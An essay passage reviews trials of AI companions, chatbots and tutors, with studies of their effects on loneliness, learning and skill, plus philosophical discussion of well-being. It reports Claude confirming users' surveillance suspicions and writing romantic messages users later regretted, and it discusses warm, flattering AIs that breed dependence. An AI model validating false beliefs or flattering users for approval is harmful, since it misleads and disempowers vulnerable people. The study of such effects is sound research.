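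A programme designed to support students' mental health did better over a longer period. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, as one would expect when students make friends, but fell faster among those using the AI. The programme also helped to maintain positive feelings such as calm, but seems to have had less effect on negative ones.

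General-purpose chatbots have mostly shown no lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in becoming friends.

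In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones. The warm versions still left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

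The warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small effect is unlikely. The trial compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how people would have fared without AI.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy with the AI. The emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but after a month the people who had them had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations probably did no direct harm, since those participants ended up much like a separate group who had spoken to the AI only once, though that comparison wasn't randomised.

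Advice produced a similar result. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. Yet the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. Very little of the advice was flagged as harmful under experts' standards, and a filter removed what was. Perhaps one conversation rarely changes a life. People given advice that drew on their personal details did seem more likely to follow it, and to feel better later, than people given generic advice.

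The evidence on companion apps is thinner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study found no overall effect on the loneliness or relationships of its 183 participants after 21 days, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial with about 90 people in each group could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the flattery trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with people. But this doesn't show which came first, since people might turn to an AI companion because their friends have already drifted away.

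*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Its best-known finding is that those who used it most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than the rest, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. This finding has the same problem, because the participants chose for themselves how long to talk.

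The researchers did randomise whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. For a given amount of use, people who spoke to it were less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were lonelier than people who could discuss anything. These differences were tiny, and they are hard to interpret because people with the voice versions talked for longer, and comparing only people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell a little across the whole trial, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

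More recent work suggests that habit matters more than some of the features people worry about. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or to the person's answers to a long survey. People's sense of closeness to the AI changed over the week mainly because they kept using it, and much less because it had this information. A law against chatbots with memories might therefore do little for Martin.

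### One model, two tutors

The most instructive trial for the ends-first view took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classrooms as they practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised without AI, another used a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints without giving the answer. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI.

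KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results as percentages, which are easier to compare if the group without AI is set at 100.

| | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

A company that looked only at how pupils did during practice would have concluded that both chatbots were helping. The plain chatbot's harm appeared only when the pupils had to work alone. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the research, explains that pupils tried to use that chatbot as a "crutch".

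By the standard of narrow alignment, the plain chatbot did well, because it gave pupils the answers they asked for. Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference in test scores can't be due to one model being more capable. The tutor's designers had judged that the purpose of practice is learning, and they built a system that would sometimes refuse what a pupil asked for. This was the kind of partial judgement about ends that the care home needed, and it made a difference of roughly 17% on a test.

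The pupils with the tutor did no better than those who had practised on their own. A head teacher could use these results to choose the tutor over the plain chatbot, but they give no reason to buy either one to raise test scores. The results come from one school and four sessions, with a model that is now more than three years old.

Skilled adults may lose abilities too. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the 6-point estimate is right, they missed growths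 in about 60 more patients per thousand.

This would be an example of the deskilling that Vallor fears, though of technical rather than moral skill. But the study was observational and compared two periods, and in the second the doctors might have been busier or the patients different. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents their results as a reassuring sign that doctors can keep learning while they use such systems.

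### Approval in real conversations

Trials last a few weeks and leave out people in crisis, for good reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens outside them, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had a model read the conversations and rate each one for the risk of "disempowerment", meaning that it could lead someone to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

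Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

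In some of the more alarming descriptions, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Others asked it for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some of these users came back to say they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The busy daughter whose assistant writes to her mother has done something similar, but she is pleased with the result.

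Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average where they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers can therefore use ratings to help detect users' regrets, but ratings are little use for finding users who are still deceived.

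These findings don't show that Claude made anyone's life worse overall. The researchers saw only single conversations, couldn't follow people afterwards, and couldn't know how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. And optimizing for approval doesn't automatically make a model worse. The researchers used a preference-predicting model, of the kind that RLHF relies on, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, and the share of such answers neither rose nor fell much. The preference model's training had also aimed at honesty and harmlessness, not just approval.

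### What no experiment can settle

Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants can accept all these findings and see them as a conflict between two preferences, rather than between preference and benefit. Some of Kirk's participants, for example, came to want the AI more while liking it less. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked a separate group of 228 people how important various kinds of support would be to them, from either an AI or someone close. These people valued understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from an AI. Yet most people who tried three AIs chose the one that offered understanding and reassurance.

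Researchers could test this defence in a further trial by telling the people who chose the flattering AI what three weeks with it tends to do, then letting them choose again. If most switched, developers who followed *informed* preferences would rarely go wrong here. If most kept the flattering AI, the researchers would have to decide whether these people were mistaken about their own good or making a trade-off they were entitled to make, and asking more people wouldn't settle that question.

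Researchers also make judgements about ends when they choose which outcomes to measure. The Turkish pupils took their test without AI. If those who had practised with the plain chatbot had been allowed to keep it, they would probably have beaten the pupils who had none, as they did during practice. A school that expects every adult to have an AI at hand could see the same results and call the plain chatbot a success. A teacher who disagrees has to say why it is good to be able to do mathematics alone. She might say that people with the skill will catch the AI's errors, which researchers could check by counting the errors they catch. Or she might say that understanding mathematics is part of a good life, which researchers can't check by counting.

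The colonoscopies are different, because patients mainly want doctors to find the growths. If the AI never failed and no clinic had to do without it, the doctors' unaided skill would matter much less. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of sailors who have satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Aristotle would count more losses as harmful, since he thinks a good life consists of using some of our abilities well.

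The same measurement can mean different things. Kirk and colleagues treated sadness at the end of a conversation as a possible sign of dependence, though between friends, sadness at parting is usually a sign that the friendship is going well. They had reason to read it differently here because people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by and were no healthier for using it. But if well-being had risen along with the sadness, they couldn't have distinguished a harmless attachment from a comfortable dependence using the figures alone.

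The standard in *Who's in Charge?* has the same limit. The paper holds that people must discover their own values, so it measures whether they act on those values, not whether the values are good. By this standard, Martin may be fine. He knows that his companion is a machine, he asked for it to be his only company, and he has no regrets. An Aristotelian would object that the analysis leaves out his lack of friends, and a hedonist would ask only how he feels.

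These disagreements matter less when every account of a good life supports the same conclusion. A hedonist who liked the idea of a warm, flattering AI has reason to reconsider, because the lift in mood faded over the month. So does a desire theorist, if users would rather get their comfort from their families. The two can agree that a company should change its product without agreeing on what makes a life good, and that may be enough for much of what developers now sell.

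A trial wouldn't be enough to show whether an AI companion makes people's lives better if some results favored the companion and others didn't. Suppose a five-year trial assigns a thousand divorced men to an AI companion and a thousand to none. At the end, the men with a companion rate their days at 7.5 out of 10 on average and see a friend twice a year. The others rate their days at 7.0 and see a friend twice a month. A larger trial would make these numbers more precise, but the researchers would still have to judge which group was living better.
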